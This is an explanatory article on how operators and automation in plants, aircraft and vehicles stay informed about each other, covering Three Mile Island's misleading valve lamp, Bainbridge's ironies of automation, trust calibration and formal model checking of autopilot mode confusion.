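# Mutual understanding between people and machines in critical infrastructure

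## Background: operators, automation and what each can see of the other

People and machines together run power plants, refineries, electricity grids, aircraft, ships, trains and a growing number of cars. The people act on what they believe the machines are doing, and the machines act on whatever signals they get from the people. Mutual understanding here means that the person in charge knows what the machine is doing and will do next, and that the machine has some usable information about what the person has noticed, wants and believes.

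When the pressure in a pressurised tank rises past a set point, a pressure switch sends current to a solenoid, which opens a relief valve and lets steam escape. When the pressure falls again, the switch cuts the current and the valve should close. The operator assumes that a lamp in the control room is lit whenever the valve is open. The designers could wire that lamp to a limit switch, which the valve itself presses at the end of its travel, or to the current in the solenoid. A lamp wired to the current goes dark when the current stops, even if the valve has stuck open and the tank is still emptying. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979.

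IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, counts the missing valve position indicator among the root causes of the Three Mile Island accident and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* recommends a limit switch on the valve, plus an alarm whenever the switch and the command disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also included design changes to give "positive indication of valve position" in *Task II.D* of the action plan that followed the accident. Limit switches can fail too. The NRC describes a case in which the control room had no indication that a valve had tripped, because its limit switch was out of adjustment. The plant's owner began sending someone to look at the valve every day.

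There is a second gap, which better wiring would not close. When the operator sees the dark lamp and concludes that the valve is shut, no instrument in the plant registers that conclusion. The control system receives only the operator's next command, such as cutting the flow of water into the tank, and carries it out even though the command makes sense only if the valve is closed.

The *operator* is the person responsible for a running system. Here that person sits in a control room; elsewhere it is a pilot, a driver, a ship's officer, a signaller, or a remote assistant who advises a driverless vehicle. *Automation* is any machine function that senses, decides or acts in place of a person, which includes the pressure switch and its solenoid as well as a learned model. The *interface* is the set of displays, alarms and controls through which operator and machine inform and direct each other.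 A *protocol* is an agreed sequence of messages and confirmations between them. For example, the command to close goes out, the limit switch confirms the new position within a few seconds, and the operator acknowledges it. A lamp wired to the solenoid shows that the command was sent, but not whether it was carried out.

The operator's job in such a plant is *supervisory control*: setting goals for automation, watching it and stepping in when needed. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides the work into six activities. The supervisor plans, gives the computer its commands, monitors their execution, discovers when the computer has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies or to reprogram it, and learns from experience. The stuck valve prevents the supervisor from discovering the failure, and therefore from intervening.

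A *mode* is a machine setting that determines what the same input or event will cause. For example, the panel may let the operator set the relief valve to automatic or manual. In automatic, rising pressure opens the valve, but in manual the valve stays shut until someone turns a switch. *Mode confusion* means that the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, as when a maintenance crew has left the valve in manual and the operator expects it to open by itself. The stuck valve involves a different error, because the operator knows which mode the valve is in but is wrong about its position.

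Both errors stem from a *mental model*, a person's working idea of how a system behaves and what it will do next. The belief that a dark lamp means a closed valve is part of one, and it is correct on a panel where the lamps follow limit switches. Operators use their mental models to build *situation awareness*, which has three levels, namely perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. An operator who reads a high temperature on the pipe below the valve has reached the first level. Understanding it would mean realising that steam is still passing through, and projection would mean working out when the tank will run short of water. An operator who also sees the dark lamp may well decide that the pipe is hot because the valve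 opened a moment ago. The operator has then perceived the temperature correctly, but the wrong mental model has led to errors in understanding and projection.

### Two directions of visibility

The operator needs to see the machine's state, intentions and limits. "Intentions" here means only the goal the automation is set to pursue and the action it will take next. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, gives a fuller list for AI systems: the information the system is using, its interpretation and forecast, its current mode, goals and assigned functions, its projected actions, and how well it can perform now and in upcoming situations.

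An automatic system's limits are the easiest thing for designers to leave out, because a good controller tends to hide them. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend appears on the displays until the fault is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", even though engineers usually count a gradual decline in performance as a virtue.

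Three kinds of information about the operator are useful to the machine: attention (what the operator is looking at and taking in), intention (what the operator is trying to achieve) and belief (what the operator thinks is true). The machine usually gets less information about the operator than the operator gets about the machine. An operator who turns a switch to "close" presumably wants the valve closed, but the command rarely reveals why. The machine gets no evidence of the operator's beliefs until the operator acts on them.

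In his report, Sheridan defines *calibration* as the correspondence between the expectations of one person or machine and a reference, which is either the expectations of another or the truth. One of his measures of mismatch is the relative entropy, C = Σ q log(q/p), summed over the possible states, where p is the probability the operator gives to each state and q is its probability in the reference. If the valve is open and logarithms are taken to base 2, C is 1 bit for an operator who thinks open and closed equally likely, and about 6.6 bits for one who is 99% sure that the valve is closed. C is infinite for an operator who has ruled out an open valve, and Sheridan adds that no amount of evidence could then change that belief in a reasoner who updates by the rules of probability. C is easy to calculate once p is known. A limit switch can supply q, but the machine lacks p because it is in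 the operator's head.

Attention looks easier to infer, because eyes can be filmed. Bainbridge already mentions a 1981 suggestion that a computer might follow operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly. In one small experiment 45 years later, the signal was still faint. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its changes to speed, heading, altitude and flaps followed a simple rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After long waits the volunteers responded more slowly, and their eyes had moved less and rested longer in one place. From eye data in the six seconds before each change, a classifier could tell slow responses from fast ones at best 56% of the time, compared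 with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable to base an alarm on, and response speed is much easier to infer than what someone believes about an autopilot.

A machine could ask the operator to explain an action, as people on a crew routinely do ("why are you cutting the water?"). But answering takes time, and operators tend to have none to spare when the answer matters most.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

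Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to do without them. The designer automates every task he or she can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, whether or not people are good at it. The operator's job then consists largely of watching the automation and taking over when it fails. By that point something is probably already wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work, and the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

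Automation also removes the practice that operators need to maintain their skills. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades with disuse, especially the sense of timing, so someone who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. That operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from clumsy handling. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

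Some of the loss happens within a single shift. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation doesn't have that time, and has to take the first actions with very little information.

Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need an automatic alarm, but it is unclear who will notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her more serious objection is that no person can verify a computer's decisions as they happen,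 because engineers install the computer to decide faster than a person and weigh more variables. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

Newer evidence for the half-hour limit is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites recent vigilance research to support a decline in performance with time on task. Ficarella and colleagues found that over 90 minutes volunteers blinked more often and for longer, but did not become clearly slower or less accurate. However, the volunteers had a break halfway, something happened at least every 92 seconds, and the analysis excluded the roughly one trial in ten that drew no response, where a lapse of attention would most likely show. The limit seems safest as a claim about displays on which almost nothing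 happens, and those are, unfortunately, typical of a reliable plant.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators briefly take manual control in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible, but she conceded that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are more critical of such remedies. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem worse, and they apply the idea to the human factors discipline's own reliance on training, procedures and design.

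Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a few studies and anecdotes, including one about a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. The studies it cites have mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Pilots in a study by Johannsen and Rouse reported planning less deeply under autopilot when the environment was abnormal, but more deeply in an aircraft emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* also acknowledges that automation has made flying safer overall. These findings don't refute Bainbridge, whose claim is about the job that remains for the person, not the average performance of the whole system.

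Others have since applied the argument outside control rooms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to people who delegate work to AI agents, and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skills that oversight requires. Bainbridge had much the same worry about the next generation of plant operators.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise automation are less able to notice a problem, understand it and take over than people who have been in control throughout. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. *Human control of AI systems* describes an operator who has little or no situation awareness and is slow to identify a problem or unable to respond properly. Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and weaker mental engagement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*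 also treats the problem as a decline in attention.

Operators' skills decay over months or years, and refresher training can restore them. Their awareness of the present situation can slip within minutes, even if they are fully trained, and it takes time to rebuild. An accurate indicator lamp is therefore of limited help, because the operator who reads it may have lost track of everything else needed to interpret it.

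Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over as a system's automation becomes more extensive and more reliable. She cites a count of 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. The count shows that the problem is real, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody counted the flights on which pilots had similar trouble without an accident.

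Critical infrastructure makes all of this more dangerous. Its physical processes can move faster than a person can respond. Bainbridge thought that where a failure develops within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response has to be automatic, and that if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators also cannot always shut a system down immediately. An aircraft's crew, for example, has to stabilise it in the air first. Emergencies are rare, so an operator's first experience of a particular kind may be a real one. Failures also spread. When a transmission line drops out of a power grid, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload, so a misunderstanding in one control room can cause an emergency for neighbouring ones.

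Several kinds of evidence bear on how to keep operators and machines informed about each other. Theory sets out what each would have to know, including their *common ground*, the things each knows that the other knows too. Formal models let analysts check a design for mode confusion before anyone builds it. Accident investigators have reconstructed what operators saw and believed at a reactor, at refineries, on a power grid, and in aircraft, ships and trains, though they seldom learn how often the same design worked well. Crash reports and service records from road vehicles cover far more machines in less detail. Simulator experiments compare displays under controlled conditions, and other experiments test handovers of control and sensors that track the operator's state. Studies of AI advisers in control rooms are more recent. Regulators also require trials with the people who will run a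 system before it enters service.

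## What theory says operators and machines must know about each other

When one operator asks another to close a valve, they usually make sure the request was understood before either relies on it. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process *grounding* because it makes the request part of the pair's common ground. They wrote about conversations between people, but interface designers face the same problem whenever an operator sends a command or a machine raises an alarm.

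### Grounding a message

In this account, a speaker presents a message, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Until then, the speaker can't tell whether the listener missed the message, noticed it without catching the words, caught the words without understanding them, or understood. People therefore look for positive evidence rather than assuming success until someone objects. The listener may nod or say "yeah", give a reply that fits the question, or keep paying attention, which often shows in the eyes.

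The amount of evidence people need that a message has been understood depends on its purpose. Clark and Brennan's *grounding criterion* is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. A listener taking down a phone number must get every digit right, and in one study they cite, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Giving evidence of understanding also takes effort, and people try to minimise the combined effort of both parties. A nod in face-to-face conversation takes almost no effort and arrives at exactly the right moment, whereas typing "okay" in a keyboard conversation is slower and may interrupt the other person.

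A control panel is a poor medium by this standard. The automation can't detect a puzzled look or a hesitation, and it can't detect that the operator has turned away unless designers have installed sensors to do so. When an operator presses "acknowledge" on an alarm, the system records only the button press, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a response that fits the fault.

Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, worked out what the user needs from the machine in return. She distinguishes eight states a system can be in with respect to a command: not attending, attending, receiving, recognising, interpreting, intending, acting and reporting. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed that the system was acting on the command to close the valve, but operators read it as a report that the valve had closed.

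Error messages don't catch every misunderstanding, though designers often assume they are enough. In Brennan's example, a user copies two reports into a folder that doesn't exist. The computer writes the first report into a file with the folder's name, then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so no error message appears, and the user would notice only if the computer's reply showed the destination. But confirming everything is tedious, and people start answering "yes" automatically. Brennan recommends asking for confirmation before risky commands, echoing commands back after recent misunderstandings, and giving less feedback while things go well. She also wants users to be able to tell the system when it has misinterpreted them, which most interfaces of the time didn't allow.

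### Norman's case for better feedback

Bainbridge traced operators' difficulties to the work that automation leaves for them. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued instead that the fault lies in poor feedback, not in too much automation. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting, and the society's journal published it in 1990.

One of Norman's examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman asks what would have happened if the first officer had been flying by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is equally automated whether the autopilot or the first officer does it. The first officer, however, would probably have mentioned having to correct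 more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause.

Norman also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. He did not answer the first officer's callouts, but he rarely did anyway, so his silence gave no warning. Norman takes this as evidence that missing feedback is dangerous with or without automation. The crash also suggests that the talkative first officer in his thought experiment is idealised. In a United Airlines simulator study that he cites, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

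Feedback also has to be noticeable. The autopilot turned the pilots' own control wheel as it compensated, so the 747's crew could have seen the problem developing. Norman took part in an informal simulator rerun of a similar incident, in which a fuel leak had unbalanced the aircraft. The second officer did not notice the turned wheel, even though he had read the report on the original incident.

Norman wanted automation to report when it was compensating more than usual. He thought programmers could easily write a monitor for any particular fault, but that nobody knew how to build one for faults in general, or how to present its reports without irritating the crew. In a later essay on automated cars, he recalled the paper as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. Better feedback may not solve that problem, since a complacent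 supervisor may not look at it. It also would not restore the manual skills whose loss worried Bainbridge.

### Ten demands on a machine that works with people

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) start from what people do when they work together. The participants enter a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to cooperate. They can predict and redirect each other's actions, and they maintain common ground. The compact obliges anyone who is dropping out to tell the others. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect predictable driving.

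Two of the ten challenges are making the machine's status, intentions and upcoming actions obvious, and making its behavior predictable. A machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder for the operator to predict.

A machine needs a model of what the other participants intend and whether they are in trouble, and it needs to interpret their signals, including pauses and changes of pace. Klein and colleagues thought that few systems attempted this, so people have to make up for it. During an army exercise they observed, a critical event appeared on a shared display, and the commander called a staff member to check that he or she had seen it, because the technology did not show whether this had happened.

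People also need to be able to direct the machine by setting limits on its actions while it is running, negotiating its goals when circumstances change, and revising plans with it step by step instead of receiving a finished plan.

The remaining three challenges require a machine to enter into the compact, help direct people's attention, and limit the effort that coordination takes. The usual way to direct attention is an alarm that trips at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues point out that a threshold that ignores context typically trips either too early, and therefore too often, or too late for the crew to prepare. They don't offer a better rule, or a way to measure whether a machine has met any of the ten challenges.

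### Coactive design and the interdependence table

Coactive design turns similar ideas into a procedure. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed it for robots that work with people. In an earlier paper, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) had set out its premise: designers should understand how people and machine will depend on each other, and let that guide what they build the machine to do on its own. *Coactive Design* names three requirements:

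- *Observability*: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of what it knows about the task.
- *Predictability*: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- *Directability*: each party can influence what the other does, by command, advice or warning.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked for observability and directability, but they included the machine's next action in what users should observe. Control engineers use similar terms more strictly. To them, a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs, and controllable if its inputs can bring it to any desired state. Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *Striving for safety*, apply both ideas to whole organisations, relating communication to observability and decisions to controllability.

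The method's main tool is the interdependence table. Designers break a task into steps and ask who could perform each one, how reliably, and how anyone else could help. Some help is essential, while other help only makes the step faster or more reliable. Either kind implies something that one party must be able to see, predict or direct. Suppose a controller drains an overfilled vessel into a storage tank while an operator supervises. A simplified table might look like this:

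| Step | What the controller can do | How the operator can help | What the display must show | What the operator must be able to command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the high level | Read a level sensor, but not tell whether it has drifted | Compare it with a second gauge | Both readings and the level limit | Switch the controller to the other sensor |
| Choose where to drain | Follow a fixed rule, without knowing that the storage tank is under repair | Rule out that tank | The planned destination and target level, before the valve opens | Change either one, or forbid draining |
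| Drain | Open the valve, but not free it if it sticks | Send someone to the valve | The command, the measured valve position, and the actual and expected levels | Pause, or take manual control |
| Stop | Close the valve at the target level, unless it sticks open | Close a backup valve | When the valve will close, and whether it has | Close the valve early, or close the backup |

The last two columns follow from the two before them. For example, the operator can rule out the tank under repair only if the display shows that tank before the valve opens and some command lets the operator choose a different one.

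The "Drain" row requires more than the level because different faults can change the level in the same way. Suppose the vessel has a floor area of 2 square metres and the level must fall from 3 metres to 2. The open valve lets out a steady 0.5 cubic metres a minute while 0.1 still flows in, so the level falls by (0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2 metres a minute and reaches the target in 5 minutes. If the valve sticks half open and lets out only 0.25, the level falls by 0.075 metres a minute and takes more than 13 minutes. An operator who can compare the actual level with the expected one would see a gap of 12.5 centimetres after the first minute. But the level would fall just as slowly if the valve were fully open and the inflow had risen to 0.35. The two faults need different responses but produce the same level readings, so the display must also show the valve's measured position.

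The controller depends on the operator for information too. It can avoid the tank under repair only if the operator has a way to enter that fact. It also can't tell whether anyone has noticed a stuck valve unless it asks for a response. If none comes, it could alert someone else. But the table covers only the dependencies its authors think of, so an unforeseen fault may leave the operator without the right reading or command.

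### Seeing into and seeing through

The table is based on the assumption that operators should see what the controller is doing, but some designers aim for the opposite. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish two senses of "transparency". In the *seeing-into* sense, usual in human factors, operators can see the automation's goals, activities and inner workings. In the *seeing-through* sense, which comes from fields such as remote manipulation and computer networks, the automation is so unobtrusive that people feel they are acting directly on the task. A request for "transparent automation" could therefore lead to either of two opposite designs.

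Electronic stability control in cars is a successful seeing-through design. It silently corrects a loss of grip while the driver brakes or steers, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. Boeing took the same approach to MCAS and left it out of the 737 MAX's flight crew manual. This software pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. On two flights a faulty sensor reading triggered it. The pilots struggled against a system they could not understand, and both aircraft crashed.

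Boeing wrongly assumed that MCAS would never need a pilot's help. An interdependence table is one way to test such an assumption, because operators must be able to see into any step that may need their help. Skraaning and colleagues found no existing guidance on choosing between the two kinds of design. They suggest a "translucent" compromise, which would give operators a simplified account of automation too complex to show in full. The most ambitious scheme for letting operators see into automation, the situation-awareness-based transparency model, has had mixed results in experiments.

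### Trust that matches the machine's abilities

Operators can't inspect everything on a display that shows how the automation works, so they have to decide when to rely on the automation without checking. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Otherwise, operators either trust the machine too much and rely on it when they shouldn't, or trust it too little and ignore it when it would have helped.

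An operator can be well calibrated on average and still make bad decisions. Suppose the drain valve closes properly 99% of the time with clean water but only 80% of the time with sludge, and one drain in five involves sludge. The valve works about 95% of the time overall. An operator who always assumes a 95% chance of closing will check the valve too often with clean water and too rarely with sludge. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, the degree to which trust follows differences in capability. It would help to display what is in the pipe, but not the valve's overall success rate, which the operator already knows.

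Lee and See also argue that people base trust on how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A display can help with all three. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) adds that signalling uncertainty can help calibrate trust if it helps the operator decide what to do and doesn't just make the system look unreliable. But Skraaning and colleagues caution that a more open display may not change trust, because trust has many sources unrelated to disclosure.

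### The objection to calling a machine a teammate

Much of this theory describes the machine as a member of a team, which can mislead. Unlike a first officer, an autopilot has no stake in the flight and does not have to answer to an employer or a regulator for its mistakes. It also lacks the understanding of the work's purpose that lets a human colleague question an instruction that makes no sense.

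The teammate metaphor could cause practical harm. People often predict what their coworkers will do by imagining what they themselves would do, and Klein and colleagues warn that this doesn't usually work with machines. An operator who thinks of the controller as a teammate may expect it to mention a leak, as any person would.

The theorists concede much of the objection. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make, and they compared possible future machines to a young child or a novice. Brennan reserves "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and uses "shared context" for computers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman separates the level of automation from the level of human control and aims for high levels of both, which doesn't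 require the machine to be a teammate.

The best reply is that the requirements still hold if machine "understanding" is only a metaphor. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" operationally for AI agents, to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. By that standard, the controller understands that the storage tank is under repair if it has a record of the repair and drains the vessel elsewhere. Engineers can test for that without settling whether machines have minds. The vessel's table does not require the controller to care about the outcome.

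The operational reading does not cover everything people expect of a colleague. A person who can no longer do the job will usually find some way to tell the others. A crashed controller can't send a message, so engineers have to meet this requirement differently, for example with an independent timer that raises an alarm when the controller's regular signal stops. Accountability has no machine equivalent and stays with the operator and the organisations that build and run the system. "Teammate" is harmless as shorthand for a list of requirements, but it is a poor guide to what a machine will do in situations the list leaves out.

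### How much to show, and when

The vessel's table calls for about ten items on the display. A plant with 200 such tasks would need 2,000, far more than an operator could follow. The theories identify which information matters, but not how much to show at once, when to show it, or how much attention each item is worth.

Li and colleagues propose an adaptive display that would add explanations and forecasts when the operator's situation awareness drops, and remove them when it recovers or when time is short. This would require a reliable measure of awareness, but the eye-movement signal in Ficarella's autopilot experiment was barely better than guessing. An adaptive display would also be less predictable, as Klein and colleagues warned about adaptive systems in general. An operator who finds a reading missing would have to work out whether the system had hidden it or the sensor had failed.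 We can't tell from theory whether the display would help operators more than its unpredictability would hinder them.

Skraaning and colleagues know of no analytical substitute for realistic tests of such designs. But tests that try to measure operators' mental models can be hard to compare. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) note in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers use interviews, thinking aloud, drawings and prediction tests, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is. For example, a new display might help operators predict when a valve will close without improving their drawings of the system. In a control room, the prediction matters more because the operator has to act on it.

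## Checking a design for mode confusion with formal models

Designers can look for some misunderstandings before they build a display or recruit anyone to test it. They write down how the machine changes mode and how an operator might think it does, and a computer searches for any sequence of events that would leave the operator wrong about the mode. Asaf Degani, then a researcher at NASA, and the control theorist Michael Heymann developed a version of this method in the early 2000s.

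### Running the machine and the mental model in step

The analyst describes the automation as a *state machine*, which lists the states and, for each state and event, the state that comes next. The operator's mental model is a smaller state machine, because operators don't need to know everything the automation does to use it. The display connects the two by determining which of the automation's states look different to the operator.

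The program starts both models in matching states. It applies an event to both, records the pair of states that results, and repeats this for every event and every new pair until no new pairs turn up. The search has to end because both lists are finite. A machine with six states and a mental model with two can form at most twelve pairs. Degani and Heymann's names for the mismatches can be illustrated with the relief valve that has an automatic and a manual mode:

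- An *error state* is one in which the display or mental model indicates one mode and the machine is in another, such as a panel that reads "automatic" when the valve is in manual.
- In a *restricting state*, an event can change the machine's mode in a way the mental model leaves out. For example, resetting an alarm might also switch the valve to manual without the operator knowing.
- In an *augmenting state*, the operator expects a change that the machine will not make, as when an interlock blocks the return to automatic while the pressure is high.

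### An autopilot that climbed through its target

The standard example is an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described the incident, and Rushby (2002) used it to demonstrate automated checking in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The MD-88 autopilot's "pitch mode" determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a set vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed. A separate capture setting determines whether the climb will stop at a target altitude. When the aircraft gets close to the target with capture armed, the autopilot switches to a pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarms capture. If the pilot then selects another pitch mode, the levelling-off ends and the autopilot will no longer stop the climb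 at the target altitude.

One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 as the target, which armed capture, and switched to the airspeed mode while passing 4,000 feet. Three seconds later, the autopilot began levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at that rate, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." Capture had armed, but had then disarmed automatically. The captain pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

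Rushby's model keeps only the mode changes and leaves out speeds and altitudes. The table below gives its transitions, with the two climbing modes merged because they behave alike here. "Levelling off" is the special pitch mode, and "capture pending" means the autopilot is set to stop at the target, either because capture is armed or because the aircraft is already levelling off. Each letter in the last five columns is the state that follows the event.

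| State | Capture pending? | Pilot sets speed or climb rate | Pilot selects altitude hold | Pilot presses capture button | Aircraft nears target | Aircraft reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: climbing, not armed | No | A | D | B | A | A |
| B: climbing, armed | Yes | B | E | A | C | D |
| C: levelling off, not armed | Yes | A | D | F | C | D |
| D: holding altitude, not armed | No | A | D | E | D | D |
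| E: holding altitude, armed | Yes | B | E | D | C | D |
| F: levelling off, armed | Yes | B | E | C | C | D |

The mental model has only two states, capture on and capture off. The button switches between them, and reaching the target turns capture off. Nothing else affects it, so a pilot with this model expects to be free to change the climb rate on the way up. Rushby gave both models to Murφ, a program that tries every possible order of events. In 0.24 seconds, on a 1990s desktop computer, it found this sequence:

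| Event | Machine's state | Capture pending in the machine? | Capture on in the mental model? | Machine's state after the repair described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | No | No | A |
| Pilot presses capture button | B | Yes | Yes | B |
| Aircraft nears target | C | Yes | Yes | F |
| Pilot sets a climb rate | A | No | Yes | B |

The last row is the error state the captain was in. The disagreement starts one step earlier, when the machine disarms capture, but at that point it doesn't affect where the aircraft will stop.

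### Repairing the logic

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analysed the case by hand. They searched a model of the software for features that tend to mislead operators, including mode changes that no operator commands, and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is actually holding the target altitude. When Rushby put their repair into the model, Murφ found that selecting altitude hold partway up would now disarm capture, which does not happen in the mental model. Rushby undid that part of the repair. Murφ then found that pressing the capture button while the aircraft was levelling off would disarm capture without stopping the levelling-off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and Murφ then found no errors in any of the seven remaining states (five when the climbing modes are merged).

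The repair takes two edits to the table. An armed aircraft that nears its target now goes to F instead of C, and pressing the button in F has no effect. State C disappears. The first edit alone prevents the captain's error state, because turning the wheel now leads from F to B, where capture is still armed.

The clean result for Rushby's final model is incomplete, because the rule that makes the autopilot ignore the button also stops the mental model from responding to it. A pilot who pressed the button and believed that capture was off would be in an error state, because the autopilot would still be set to stop at the target. The program could not find this error state because the pilot in the model never forms that belief. The repair also has physical problems that a model without altitudes can't represent. When the pilot turns the wheel near the target, the autopilot starts climbing with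 capture armed and may immediately begin levelling off again. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might need extra logic to stop the autopilot from switching rapidly back and forth. Even with capture armed, an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet a minute may not be able to level off in time.

### The least a display must show

The analyst can use the same table to find the minimum the display must show. Here the operator must be able to tell whether capture is pending, so the analyst first divides the states into {A, D}, where it isn't, and {B, C, E, F}, where it is. If one action takes two members of a group to different groups, the operator can't predict its result without telling those members apart, so the analyst splits the group. Setting a climb rate leads from B, E and F to B, where capture is pending, but from C to A, where it isn't, so C needs its own indication. Pressing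 the capture button turns capture off in B and E, but in F the aircraft continues levelling off, so F needs its own indication too. No further splits are needed, and the final groups are {A, D}, {B, E}, {C} and {F}.

The MD-88's displays already pass this test. One window shows whether capture is armed and another shows the pitch mode, and together they distinguish all four groups. The aircraft still overshot, so passing the test doesn't show that pilots will notice a display or remember what two windows mean together.

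An autopilot with simpler logic can use a simpler display. Rushby's repaired autopilot requires three indications, because pressing the button still has a different effect in F than in B and E. If the button instead cancelled the levelling-off and returned the aircraft to an ordinary climb with capture off, B, E and F would behave alike, and a single lamp, lit whenever capture is pending, would be enough. Designers can work out which indications each version of the logic requires before deciding whether to change the autopilot or add to the display.

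Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by letting the program flip the pilot's mental model at random. He added a light that shows whether capture is armed and had the pilot read it before every action. With the repaired logic, the program found no surprises after any pilot action. But in his formal model, reading the light and acting on it are a single step. In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a step-by-step slide of the incident, the pilot checks the mode display and reaches for the wheel, and the mode changes while the hand is moving. Nobody can read a new indication and stop within a tenth of a second. This is the best reason to repair the logic as well as the display, since nearing the target then no longer disarms anything. A similar gap remains at the target itself: if the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet just before the pilot turns the wheel, it climbs away with capture off, and a pilot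 who hasn't yet noticed the arrival will be surprised.

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues apply this kind of comparison to the automatic trim that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. If the autopilot was trimming the nose down, pulling back on the control column tripped a switch that stopped the motor. If MCAS was doing it, that switch was disabled and pulling back did not stop the motor. Pilots could not always tell which system was responsible, so the same action would seem to work sometimes and fail at other times, although the designers could have predicted the result each time. Under the grouping procedure, the two states needed separate indications, but the cockpit showed the same one for both. Barshi and colleagues suggest a conspicuous mode indication, an alert or better training. They did the analysis after the accidents, when they already knew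 which part of the aircraft to model, so it doesn't show that designers would have chosen the same small part beforehand.

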